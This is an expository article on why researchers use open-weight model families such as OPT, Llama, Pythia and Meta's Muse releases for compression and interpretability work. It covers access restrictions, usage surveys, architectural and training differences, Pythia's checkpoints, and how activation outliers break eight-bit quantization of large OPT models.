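# Open-weight model families such as Llama and OPT as test beds for compression and interpretability research

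## Why researchers experiment on models they can download

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers use such models to study compression and interpretability. Compression research tries to make a model smaller or reduce the computation it needs while keeping its output good. Interpretability research tries to work out which internal parts of a model produce a given behaviour. Much of the published work in both fields uses a few model families. A family is a set of models of several sizes that one developer releases with a largely shared design and training recipe. The recurring families are GPT-2 from OpenAI, OPT and Llama from Meta, and Pythia from the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

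Most people use closed systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which outsiders can reach only through an interface that the owner controls. Researchers who study the insides of language models therefore usually get their first results from a model like OPT or Llama. They need further experiments to learn whether a result also holds for a different family or a closed system, and sometimes no outsider can run those experiments.

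### Inside a transformer

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and the incoming value is 4, their product, 2, contributes to an activation. A different text changes the 4 and therefore the 2, but the weight stays 0.5.

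Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token position, the model keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, and every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. In "Anna lost her keys", for example, a head could carry information about "Anna" forward to the position of "her". Each layer also has feed-forward neurons, which process each position separately. A given neuron might take a high value on, say, words for weather. But Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several kinds of input.

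Compression papers usually measure damage to a model by its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token on some text, where lower is better. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the perplexity over N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing at random among four options.

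Pruning removes weights, attention heads, layers or other blocks from a trained model. A crude version sets the smallest weights to zero, so that 0.9, −0.02, 0.4 and 0.01 become 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. The share of zeros, here 50%, is called the sparsity. Post-training quantization keeps all the weights but stores them, and sometimes the activations, with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so four-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest one. This shrinks a model with seven billion weights from 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to about 3.5.

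Suppose an interpretability researcher is studying how a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A circuit for this behaviour is a subset of the model's components, perhaps a few attention heads and some neurons, that accounts for the answer. Ablation removes a component or replaces its output with a neutral value, such as its average over many texts. If "Paris" then loses most of its probability, the component mattered. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another, for example from a run on "The capital of Italy is" into the same place in the France run. If the answer changes to "Rome", that activation carried the information about the country.

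Such edits can be very small. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) set three feed-forward neurons to 10 in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, at the end of the prompt "The truth is the". The edit changed the output from "truth" to "lie".

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Authors define "open" differently. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets a fairly exacting standard for an open-weight model. The developer must supply the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and obtain the whole probability distribution. The paper defines a closed model as a system that accepts text, processes it in a hidden way, and returns text.

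The developer of a fully open model releases not only the weights but also the training data, the training code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as the most open models in existence. Llama is less open because Meta publishes its weights but not its training data.

Researchers who prune a model must be able to change its weights, then run the altered version to measure the change in perplexity. Those who study circuits must be able to read and overwrite activations in the middle of a run. Commercial interfaces allow neither. OpenAI's service for fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small dataset, is among the less restrictive. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reports that, as of June 2025, customers could upload up to 512 megabytes of data,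 pick one of three training methods, set a few options and watch the loss and accuracy, but could not see the model's internals. OpenAI had cut the upload limit from one gigabyte during the study.

Developers have reason to withhold activations and gradients (numbers that show how the loss would shift if a weight changed a little), because both help outsiders reverse-engineer a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that this could expose internal parameters, embedding layers, or even the weights themselves. It proposes interfaces that keep the parameters on the developer's servers, or evaluations on the developer's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces an arrangement similar to the latter, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess the company's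 models, safeguards and monitoring in a secure on-site environment. The arrangement is for those four organisations, so a university group that wants to delete a third of a GPT model's weights still has to find another model.

### What a scientist can conclude from each kind of access

Most of the paper by Michaelov and colleagues is about the problems with drawing scientific conclusions from closed models. One is that a product can change while its name stays the same, which they call the versioning problem. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a March and a June version in 2023, and the two versions' scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by as much as 60%. Neither GPT-3.5 version is still available, so nobody can rerun the test on them. A provider could fix this by letting users choose an exact version and promising to keep it available, but Michaelov and colleagues know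 of none that does. Researchers who download a model avoid the problem because the file doesn't change.

The credit assignment problem arises because a chat product contains more than a language model. It may also include a hidden system prompt (instructions the provider places before the user's text), filters, web search, other tools, and an undisclosed rule for picking tokens from the model's probabilities. For example, a language model does better at arithmetic with a calculator attached, but someone who sees only the answers cannot tell how much of the arithmetic the model did.

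Even with a stable, bare language model, researchers would still face the information restriction problem, because text output hides most of what a model computes. In one of the paper's examples, Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something. "Leaves" and "water" are both unlikely continuations, but only leaves would make a pillow, so a good test of the model's grasp of the physical world is whether it gives "leaves" the higher probability. The model's top choice may well be neither word, so its text output may not show which of the two is more probable. Some interfaces return probabilities for the text they generate, but the authors know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both early systems, that has offered them for tokens the user chooses.

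Michaelov and colleagues match these problems to research goals as follows.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Producing a solution that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating what a model does | Only in principle: needs a remedy for versioning | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle: needs remedies for versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
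| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only in principle: needs remedies for all three problems | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes: may also need training data or code |

The bottom row of the table covers circuit work. Its "no" applies only to outsiders, since a company's staff can examine the company's own models. Compression has no row, but the answer is the same because outsiders can't prune a model without its weights. The "sometimes" reflects cases that call for fully open models. A researcher studying how training data shaped a mechanism may need the data, the checkpoints, or several training runs of one model from different random starting points.

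One objection is that closed models are the most capable, so researchers who work carefully on open models are still studying the wrong systems. The paper argues that reported performance alone is a poor reason to choose a closed model, because the comparisons behind the reports have the problems just described. This seems fair about scores, but it is a weaker answer for someone who wants to understand the strongest systems. An exact result about a weaker model is useful to that person only if it carries over, and fixed weights make a finding about one Llama model repeatable without showing that it holds for other models.

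### How much research needs the weights

Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology set out to count what researchers do with open models that they could not do with closed ones. They picked eight families: GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon, Mistral, Phi-3, Qwen and Qwen 1.5. They chose these mainly for popularity, judged by downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and performance, judged by appearances on that site's leaderboard. For each family, they searched more than 260 million scholarly articles for papers that name it in the title or abstract, then reviewed up to 100 of the most cited. They excluded papers that only mentioned a model or only sent it prompts.

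A review of 557 papers (516 without duplicates) found that 258 of them (242 without duplicates) needed access to the weights. Among these, fine-tuning was the most common use, at 67%, followed by examining a model's internals and compressing a model, at 27% each, or roughly 70 papers. A paper could count in more than one category. The review also looked at papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 for comparison, and all 129 that used those models did so by prompting. A further search for papers that fine-tuned a closed model through an interface found eight.

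Miller and colleagues had already limited their sample to papers that needed model weights, so the 27% figures don't show how common compression or interpretability is in AI research overall. A more important limitation here is that the eight model families don't include OPT or Pythia. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria leave out models whose appeal is open training data or intermediate checkpoints, and Pythia is such a model. Their search also misses papers that use a model without naming it in the title or abstract, and researchers presenting a new pruning method have more reason to name the method there than the model they pruned. Miller and colleagues see no reason to think that such papers use models differently from those in the sample. That may be right for fine-tuning, but it looks doubtful for compression and interpretability, and their count probably understates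 both. The count covers only papers published from 2019 to 2024.

For a much larger and more recent survey, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) used software to search 21 million full-text articles for papers that used a language model rather than merely mentioned one. This was difficult because "Llama", "Falcon" and "OPT" all have other meanings. The classifier that separated use from mention agreed with its reference labels 89% of the time. The search identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin divides them into papers that use a single model family, which tend to be applied work, and papers that use several, which tend to be research on AI itself.

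In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the single-family papers used an open-weight family, and 87.2% of the multi-family papers included at least one. The shares by family were:

| Family | Single-family papers | Multi-family papers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.7% | 6.4% |

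Llama's share of papers using several model families peaked at 58.7% in 2024, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has overtaken it. Dunivin interprets the growth in open-weight use as the rise of particular Chinese models more than a turn towards open science. Among papers using a single model family in 2026, 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China, after adjustment for research field and date. Other open-weight models were used in 15.0% of the papers with a Chinese institution and 18.5% of those with no visible link. If openness itself were the attraction, one would expect Chinese institutions to favour Llama and Mistral as well.

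The same paper also gives a lower figure, 35.8%, which covers only single-family papers with an author's country on record. Recent Qwen papers often lacked that information, which probably explains much of the gap.

None of these percentages measures how much research needs access to model weights, because a paper that only sends prompts to a Llama model on a rented server counts as open-weight use, just like one that examines the model's internals.

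### Sizes, hardware and old results

These models are also practical to work with. A family comes in several sizes (Llama 2 ranges from 7 to 70 billion parameters), so researchers can test whether an effect grows or fades with scale while most of the design stays the same. Most models in the CSET study have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and Miller and colleagues note that models of that size can run on one graphics processor or a small cluster, depending on how compressed they are.

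Experiments get much harder on models with more than 70 billion parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a 530-billion-parameter model, which needs about a terabyte of GPU memory to run at 16-bit precision. That requires at least 13 of the 80-gigabyte GPUs common in research laboratories, and researchers then have to adapt their experiments to a model split across several machines.

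The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports, is a shared service that lets researchers experiment on models hosted on its servers. A researcher writes ordinary Python code that specifies a place in the model and what to do there, such as "take these neurons and set them to 10". A software package called NNsight records the instructions as a graph instead of carrying them out immediately. Some links in the graph take values out of the model's computation, and others put altered values back in. NNsight sends the graph to a server that already has the model in memory, so many people can share one copy. The server adds the extra steps to a run and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

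According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, users can work with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family, and load other models and checkpoints on demand. NDIF gives out access keys for free. *eDIF* (2025) is a feasibility study for a European counterpart, with computing resources from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. The owner of a closed model could in principle offer a similar service, since NDIF's users don't need a copy of the weights. The obstacle is that owners worry about what an outsider could reconstruct from the activations.

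It is uncertain how much cheap access affects which models researchers choose. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%, even though far better open models already existed. They suspect engineering barriers were the reason, and in 2024 those barriers were surely part of it.

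Researchers also use these models to make their results comparable, which a shared server does not help with. Someone who proposes a new pruning method has to show that it beats the old ones, and the published figures for those are for OPT or an early Llama. The easiest way to compare them fairly is to run the new method on the same model. Each new result then gives the next researcher another reason to use that model. Interpretability researchers also have reason to reuse familiar models, because a head or circuit described in earlier papers is a convenient starting point. GPT-2 dates from 2019, yet it had the most downloads in 2024 of the eight families in the CSET study. Among papers with at least two citations, 1,163 named it in the title or abstract, against 522 for Llama 2.

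Relying on the same few model families makes it harder to know how general the findings are. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research has studied three broad groups of models: convolutional networks for images, text models derived from Google's BERT, and text models of the GPT type. They call it a somewhat open question how far the findings extend beyond these groups. The GPT group alone includes GPT-2, OPT, Llama and Pythia, so checking whether a finding from OPT also holds in Llama is a fairly weak test of the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks learn similar features and circuits.

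## How the model families differ

OPT, Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia all belong to the GPT group, but they differ in the parts that make up a layer, how much text they were trained on, and what their developers released alongside the weights. The table compares them with BLOOM (from the research collaboration BigScience), OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Gemma (Google), Qwen (Alibaba) and Muse (Meta's successor to Llama). Most of the details for OPT come from *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), those for Llama 1 from *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), and those for Pythia from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which also counts the public checkpoints of GPT-2 and BLOOM.

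M, B and T stand for million, billion and trillion. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward blocks, called experts. Its "active" parameters are the ones a single token uses. The Gemma row describes the first generation and the Qwen row the third. A dash marks a detail that is not public or not certain.

| Family | Released | Sizes | Activation | Positions | Normalisation | Training tokens | Training precision | Checkpoints and data | Licence |
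|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 124M–1.5B, dense | GELU | Learned | LayerNorm | – | – | Final weights only | Modified MIT |
| OPT | May 2022 | 125M–175B, dense | ReLU | Learned | LayerNorm | 300B | fp16 | A few checkpoints, no data | Non-commercial |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 560M–176B, dense | GELU | ALiBi | LayerNorm | About 350B | bf16 (largest model) | At least 8 checkpoints, part of the data | Open, with use restrictions |
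| Llama 1 | Feb 2023 | 6.7B–65.2B, dense | SwiGLU | Rotary | RMSNorm | 1.0T–1.4T | – | Final weights only | Non-commercial |
| Pythia | April 2023 | 70M–12B, dense | GELU | Rotary | LayerNorm | 300B | fp16 | 154 checkpoints, all data | Apache 2.0 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7B–70B, dense | SwiGLU | Rotary | RMSNorm | 2T | bf16 | Final weights only | Meta's own |
| OLMo | Feb 2024 | 1B and 7B, dense | SwiGLU | Rotary | LayerNorm, nothing learned | 2T–3T | bf16 | Hundreds of checkpoints, all data | Apache 2.0 |
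| Gemma | Feb 2024 | 2B and 7B, dense | GeGLU | Rotary | RMSNorm | Up to 6T | – | Final weights only | Google's own |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | April–July 2024 | 8B–405B, dense | SwiGLU | Rotary | RMSNorm | 15T | bf16 | Final weights only | Meta's own |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 109B and 400B, MoE (17B active) | SwiGLU | Rotary in most layers | RMSNorm | 22T–40T | – | Final weights only | Meta's own |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 0.6B–32B, dense; 30B and 235B, MoE | SwiGLU | Rotary | RMSNorm | 36T | – | Final weights only | Apache 2.0 |
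| Muse Glimmer | Aug 2026 | 30B, dense | – | Rotary in three layers of four | RMSNorm on queries and keys | – | – | Final weights only | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | Oct 2026 | 816B, MoE (42B active) | – | Rotary | RMSNorm | – | – | Final weights only | Meta's own |

### Inside the layers

An activation function turns a feed-forward neuron's summed input into its output. OPT uses ReLU, the simplest one in the table, which returns max(0, x), so a neuron with an input of −3 outputs exactly 0 and adds nothing to the residual stream. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, a smooth curve close to ReLU.

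A SwiGLU layer, as in Llama, computes two numbers for each neuron, one from each of two weight matrices. It passes one number, z, through the smooth function z/(1 + e^(−z)) and multiplies the result by the other. A third matrix maps these products back to the residual stream (*Stacking Your Transformers*, 2024). If z is −3, the smooth function gives about −0.14, and if the other number is 2, the neuron outputs about −0.28. The output is almost never exactly zero, so someone who wants to count silent neurons, or skip them to save computation, has to pick a threshold in Llama but can do so directly in OPT.

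Llama's feed-forward layers have three weight matrices, while OPT's have two. The third matrix would make each layer 50% larger, so Touvron and colleagues reduced the number of neurons. In a model whose residual stream has width d, a ReLU layer usually has 4d neurons and two matrices of 4d² weights each, or 8d² in total. Llama's layers have (8/3)d neurons, so their three matrices also total 8d² weights. At a width of 4,096, Llama has about 10,900 neurons per layer and OPT has 16,384, so the same percentage of neurons is a smaller number in Llama.

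Position encoding gives the model each token's position. OPT and GPT-2 add a learned vector for each position to the input of the first layer. Rotary encoding, used in Llama, works inside the attention heads. A head computes attention scores by multiplying a query, a vector from the current position, with a key from each earlier position. Rotary encoding splits both vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With a query at position 12 and a key at position 9, the angles are 12θ and 9θ, and the product depends on the positions only through their difference, 3θ. (ALiBi, used in BLOOM, lowers the attention score by an amount that grows with distance.) A head that always attends to the previous token can therefore work differently in GPT-2 and Llama. In GPT-2 it can read position vectors from the residual stream, while in Llama it can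 use the rotation without any position vector.

Normalisation keeps the numbers entering each part of a layer at a steady size. LayerNorm subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so that (1, 3) becomes (−1, 1). RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which turns (1, 3) into roughly (0.45, 1.34). Both usually multiply the result by learned scales.

### Number formats and OPT's training run

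Meta trained OPT in fp16 and the later Llama models in bf16. Both formats use 16 bits per number, but fp16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, while bf16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. The largest number fp16 can hold is 65,504. bf16 can hold numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸, but its values are spaced eight times as far apart.

The narrow range of fp16 also makes tiny gradients round to zero. Zhang and colleagues used dynamic loss scaling to avoid this. The software multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, divides the gradients by that factor before updating the weights, and lowers the factor when a number overflows. The researchers kept the weights in fp16 and the optimizer's running statistics in 32 bits.

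Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the model. Meta also published the engineers' 114-page logbook. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by Zhang and colleagues' estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. At times the loss also diverged, rising sharply instead of falling. This tended to happen when the final layer's activations spiked in size and the scaling factor collapsed to zero.

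The OPT-175B team's usual remedy was to lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and restart from an earlier checkpoint. They also tightened the cap on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training, tried a simpler optimizer before returning to the original, and moved to a newer version of the training software. Nobody repeated the run without these changes because it would have cost too much, so their effect on the finished weights is unknown. This complicates comparisons even within the OPT family, because OPT-175B differs from OPT-13B in training history as well as size. Training precision may also affect how much quantization degrades a model.

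### Tokens per parameter

The ratio of training tokens to parameters roughly measures how much text a model has seen for its size. For OPT-175B, the token count could be either 180 billion or 300 billion. Zhang and colleagues describe a corpus of 180 billion tokens but a learning-rate schedule that runs over 300 billion, which would mean going through the corpus about 1.7 times. Biderman and colleagues report that OPT was trained on 300 billion tokens, and the reported computation of 4.3 × 10²³ operations also fits that figure better. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives 1.9 × 10²³ operations for 180 billion tokens and 3.2 × 10²³ for 300 billion.

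*Large Language Models for Computer-Aided Design* (2025), a survey, reports that Llama 2 had 40% more training data than Llama 1, an increase from 1.4 trillion tokens to about 2 trillion. It reports 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 300B | 1.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 300B | 45 |
| OPT-125M | 300B | 2,400 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2T | 29 |
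| Llama 2 7B | 2T | 286 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15T | 37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15T | 1,875 |

Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,100 times as many tokens per parameter as OPT-175B. The gap is wider when only distinct tokens are counted, because OPT-175B's ratio drops to 1.0 token per parameter.

The ratio of training text to parameters also varies widely within each family, because models of every size are trained on roughly the same text. OPT-125M has a higher ratio than Llama 3 8B. If an effect weakens or grows from the smallest OPT model to the largest, the cause could be the increase in size or the much lower ratio.

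Developers once aimed for far fewer training tokens per parameter. In 2022 a DeepMind team published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which estimate that a fixed amount of training computation yields the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per parameter, or 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues objected that this ignores the computation needed to run the model afterward. A smaller model trained on more tokens needs less computation per answer, and their 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

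Other developers also trained their models on more data per parameter. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had reached about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or some 400 tokens per parameter. Active parameters are those used for each token. The largest Qwen3 model has a ratio of about 1,600 counting only its 22 billion active parameters, but about 150 counting all 235 billion.

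Readers can infer little about how long a model was trained from its Llama-style architecture. *LACCO* (2026), a paper on distributed training, builds small models from Llama 3's components, starting at 134 million parameters, and trains each on 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers have experimented on Llama 2 and Llama 3 to find out whether a high ratio of training tokens to parameters makes a model harder to compress.

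### What a comparison of OPT and Llama can show

OPT-6.7B and the smallest Llama 1 look closely matched, since both have 6.7 billion parameters, 32 layers, 32 attention heads and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. If setting half the weights of each to zero raised perplexity far more in one than in the other, a researcher might naturally attribute the difference to Llama's SwiGLU or its longer training.

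But the Llama model also uses a different position encoding and a different normalisation. It was trained on more than three times as many tokens, with a peak learning rate two and a half times as high and batches twice as large. About 82% of its training text came from filtered web crawls and 4.5% was code from GitHub. OPT's training text combined books, news, Reddit threads and selected parts of the Pile, a public collection of English text, but left out the Pile's GitHub portion. With only one pair of models and so many differences between them, many explanations fit the result equally well, including combinations of these differences.

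The families also use different tokenizers: OPT uses GPT-2's, while Llama's splits every number into single digits. Perplexity is an average per token, and the two tokenizers split the same sentence into different pieces, so OPT's raw perplexity is not comparable with Llama's. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they compared OPT with other dialogue systems, and converted all the perplexities to GPT-2's tokens. Compression researchers usually compare each compressed model with its own original, which is a reasonable workaround, although a one-point rise still may not mean the same thing in both families.

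If the same pruning method works on both OPT and Llama, it does not depend on OPT's ReLU, learned positions or short training run, since Llama has none of them. If the method works on only one of the two, the result is much harder to interpret. To find the cause, someone has to train models that differ in only one respect, which takes a lot of compute. EleutherAI used 33,500 GPU-hours to train a single Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters.

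### Pythia and PolyPythias

Biderman and colleagues designed Pythia for controlled studies and made some choices that they expected to lower performance. The suite has eight model sizes, each trained once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. The eight models trained on each dataset receive the same text in the same order. Each model trains for 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, for a total of just under 300 billion tokens.

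EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training began, one each at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. It also released a tool that reconstructs each training batch. A researcher who sees a new behaviour appear between steps 64,000 and 65,000 can look up the text the model was trained on in that interval and check whether the other model sizes changed at the same point.

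Three case studies in the paper show what this makes possible. In the first, the team repeated the last 7% or 21% of training from a checkpoint, with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which lowered the model's gender bias on a targeted test. Because the rest of the training was the same, they could attribute the change to the pronouns. The second found that a passage's place in the training order made no difference to whether the model memorised it. The third used intermediate checkpoints to show that, after about 65,000 steps, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on arithmetic questions whose terms were common in the training data.

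OPT is much less suited to studying how models change during training. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues analysed intermediate checkpoints of OPT models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, but most of those checkpoints are not public. Biderman and colleagues found fewer than ten available, covering three model sizes.

EleutherAI designed the Pythia suite for controlled comparisons between models, but had to retrain all of it to remove inconsistencies in the first version. Three sizes had used batches of four million tokens instead of two million, and the learning rate had fallen to zero in the two largest models but only to a tenth of its peak in the others. In the final version, larger models still have lower peak learning rates, and depth does not rise steadily with size (the 410M model has 24 layers and the 1B model has 16).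 The final models score about as well as OPT models of the same size.

Pythia originally offered one run per size and dataset, so a surprising result in the 410M model could be an accident of its random starting weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to 50 at those sizes. The new runs come with about 7,000 checkpoints. Each new run has a different random seed, which changes both the initial weights and the way the software shuffles and packs documents into sequences, so a difference between two of these runs could come from either.

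Most runs of a given size ended with similar accuracy. The exceptions were two of the ten 410M runs, which fell more than two standard deviations from the mean and had both shown spikes in loss during training. A researcher who studied only one of those two would have had an unrepresentative model.

The runs agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between the original run and a new one, it settled at about 0.5. Models with nearly the same score therefore got different questions right, and an explanation of why one run answers a particular question as it does may not hold for the others. The main weakness of PolyPythias is that its models are small. The largest has a seventeenth as many parameters as Llama 2 7B, and the team stopped there because of the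 cost.

### Meta's releases from Llama to Muse

Meta's early releases were for researchers. Anyone could download the OPT models up to 66 billion parameters for non-commercial use, but OPT-175B required an application. Meta (2022) reported that by July 2022 more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had applied and 668 entities had access. Llama 1 was also released to researchers, and Meta began to allow most commercial use with Llama 2. The models were dense until April 2025, when Meta switched to mixture-of-experts designs for Llama 4, with 109 and 400 billion parameters.

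A year later Meta stopped releasing the weights of its best model. Muse Spark, announced on 8 April 2026, was proprietary. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama, and *Life After Llama* noted that Meta did not disclose its parameter count, architecture or training data. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that the Muse family would include open models, and two followed within seven months.

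Muse Glimmer came out on 10 August. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), it is a dense model with 28 billion parameters for text and 2 billion for images, which Meta distilled from the larger Muse. It is about the size of the models compression researchers already use, but its layers differ from ordinary Llama layers. Three in every four use rotary encoding and attend only to the last 2,048 tokens, while the fourth attends to the whole text and has no position encoding. A circuit that relies on relative position may have to avoid every fourth layer.

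On 15 October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them, or about 5%, for each token. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), it is an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and it shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3. It is therefore unusually close to a commercial system, although the later training differs. Muse Wonder, which Meta introduced three days earlier as its most capable model, remains closed.

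Most of the experiments that follow use dense models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. A 7B model fits on one graphics card. At 16 bits per weight, Muse Spark Open takes about 1,630 gigabytes and needs at least 21 cards with 80 gigabytes each. Meta advertises that the model runs on two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each, which leaves room for at most 10 bits per weight, so the desktop version must be compressed. The model's design also raises questions that don't arise for OPT or Llama 2, such as whether one can delete whole experts.

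Some developers now compress their models before release. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b with most of their weights already in a four-bit format. Each group of 32 weights shares an eight-bit scale, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight. OpenAI applied the format during the later stages of training so that the models could adapt to it. With OPT or Llama, researchers measure the damage from quantization by comparing the four-bit model with the 16-bit original. They cannot make this comparison for gpt-oss because OpenAI published no 16-bit original.

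### How far open models are behind closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The average gap on the index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points.

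How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Estimates based on when a model first passes a given score may also overstate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model over a threshold tends to be one that got lucky on the test, and that benchmark organisations usually run more closed models than open ones. Closed models therefore have more chances to pass early by luck.

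The best open models lag the state of the art by four months, but compression and interpretability papers rarely use them and usually study older ones. At the end of 2026, Llama 3 8B is more than two and a half years old, OPT is more than four, and GPT-2 is seven.

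## Large activations in OPT and eight-bit quantization

In 2022, researchers found that rounding both weights and activations to eight bits severely degraded the performance of large OPT models but harmed smaller ones much less. This suggested that size was the cause. A second team tested this explanation by training its own models and found that the training recipe also mattered.

### How one large number spoils the others

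The simplest eight-bit method, absmax quantization, turns a list of numbers into whole numbers between −127 and 127. It multiplies every number by 127 divided by the largest magnitude in the list, then rounds. Dividing the results by the same factor approximately recovers the original numbers.

For the list (0.2, −1.2, 0.7, 2), the factor is 127/2 = 63.5. If the last number is 60 instead of 2, the factor falls to about 2.12.

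| Original number | Stored, if the last number is 2 | Recovered | Stored, if the last number is 60 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.2 | −76 | −1.20 | −3 | −1.42 |
| 0.7 | 44 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 or 60 | 127 | 2 | 127 | 60 |

The large number survives perfectly, but the first number disappears and the third loses a third of its value.

Rounding only the weights avoids most of this trouble, because large values are mainly a problem in activations. Weight-only rounding saves memory, but the chip still has to multiply in 16 bits. If both weights and activations are in eight bits, the chip can use faster integer arithmetic.

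A common refinement, vector-wise quantization, gives each token's activations their own scaling factor and does the same for each column of the weight matrix. A 60 in one token's activations then doesn't reduce the precision of other tokens' activations. This doesn't help if the same hidden dimension is large for nearly every token, since nearly all the tokens then have a large value of their own.

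### LLM.int8() and the jump at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found exactly that pattern. They measured perplexity on web text for five models that Meta had trained with its Fairseq software, and used OPT for a separate test of accuracy on four tasks. The perplexities were:

| Parameters | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
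| 32-bit original | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Eight-bit, vector-wise | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With vector-wise quantization, the 13B model did worse than the 2.7B one. On the accuracy test, the largest OPT models did no better than random guessing.

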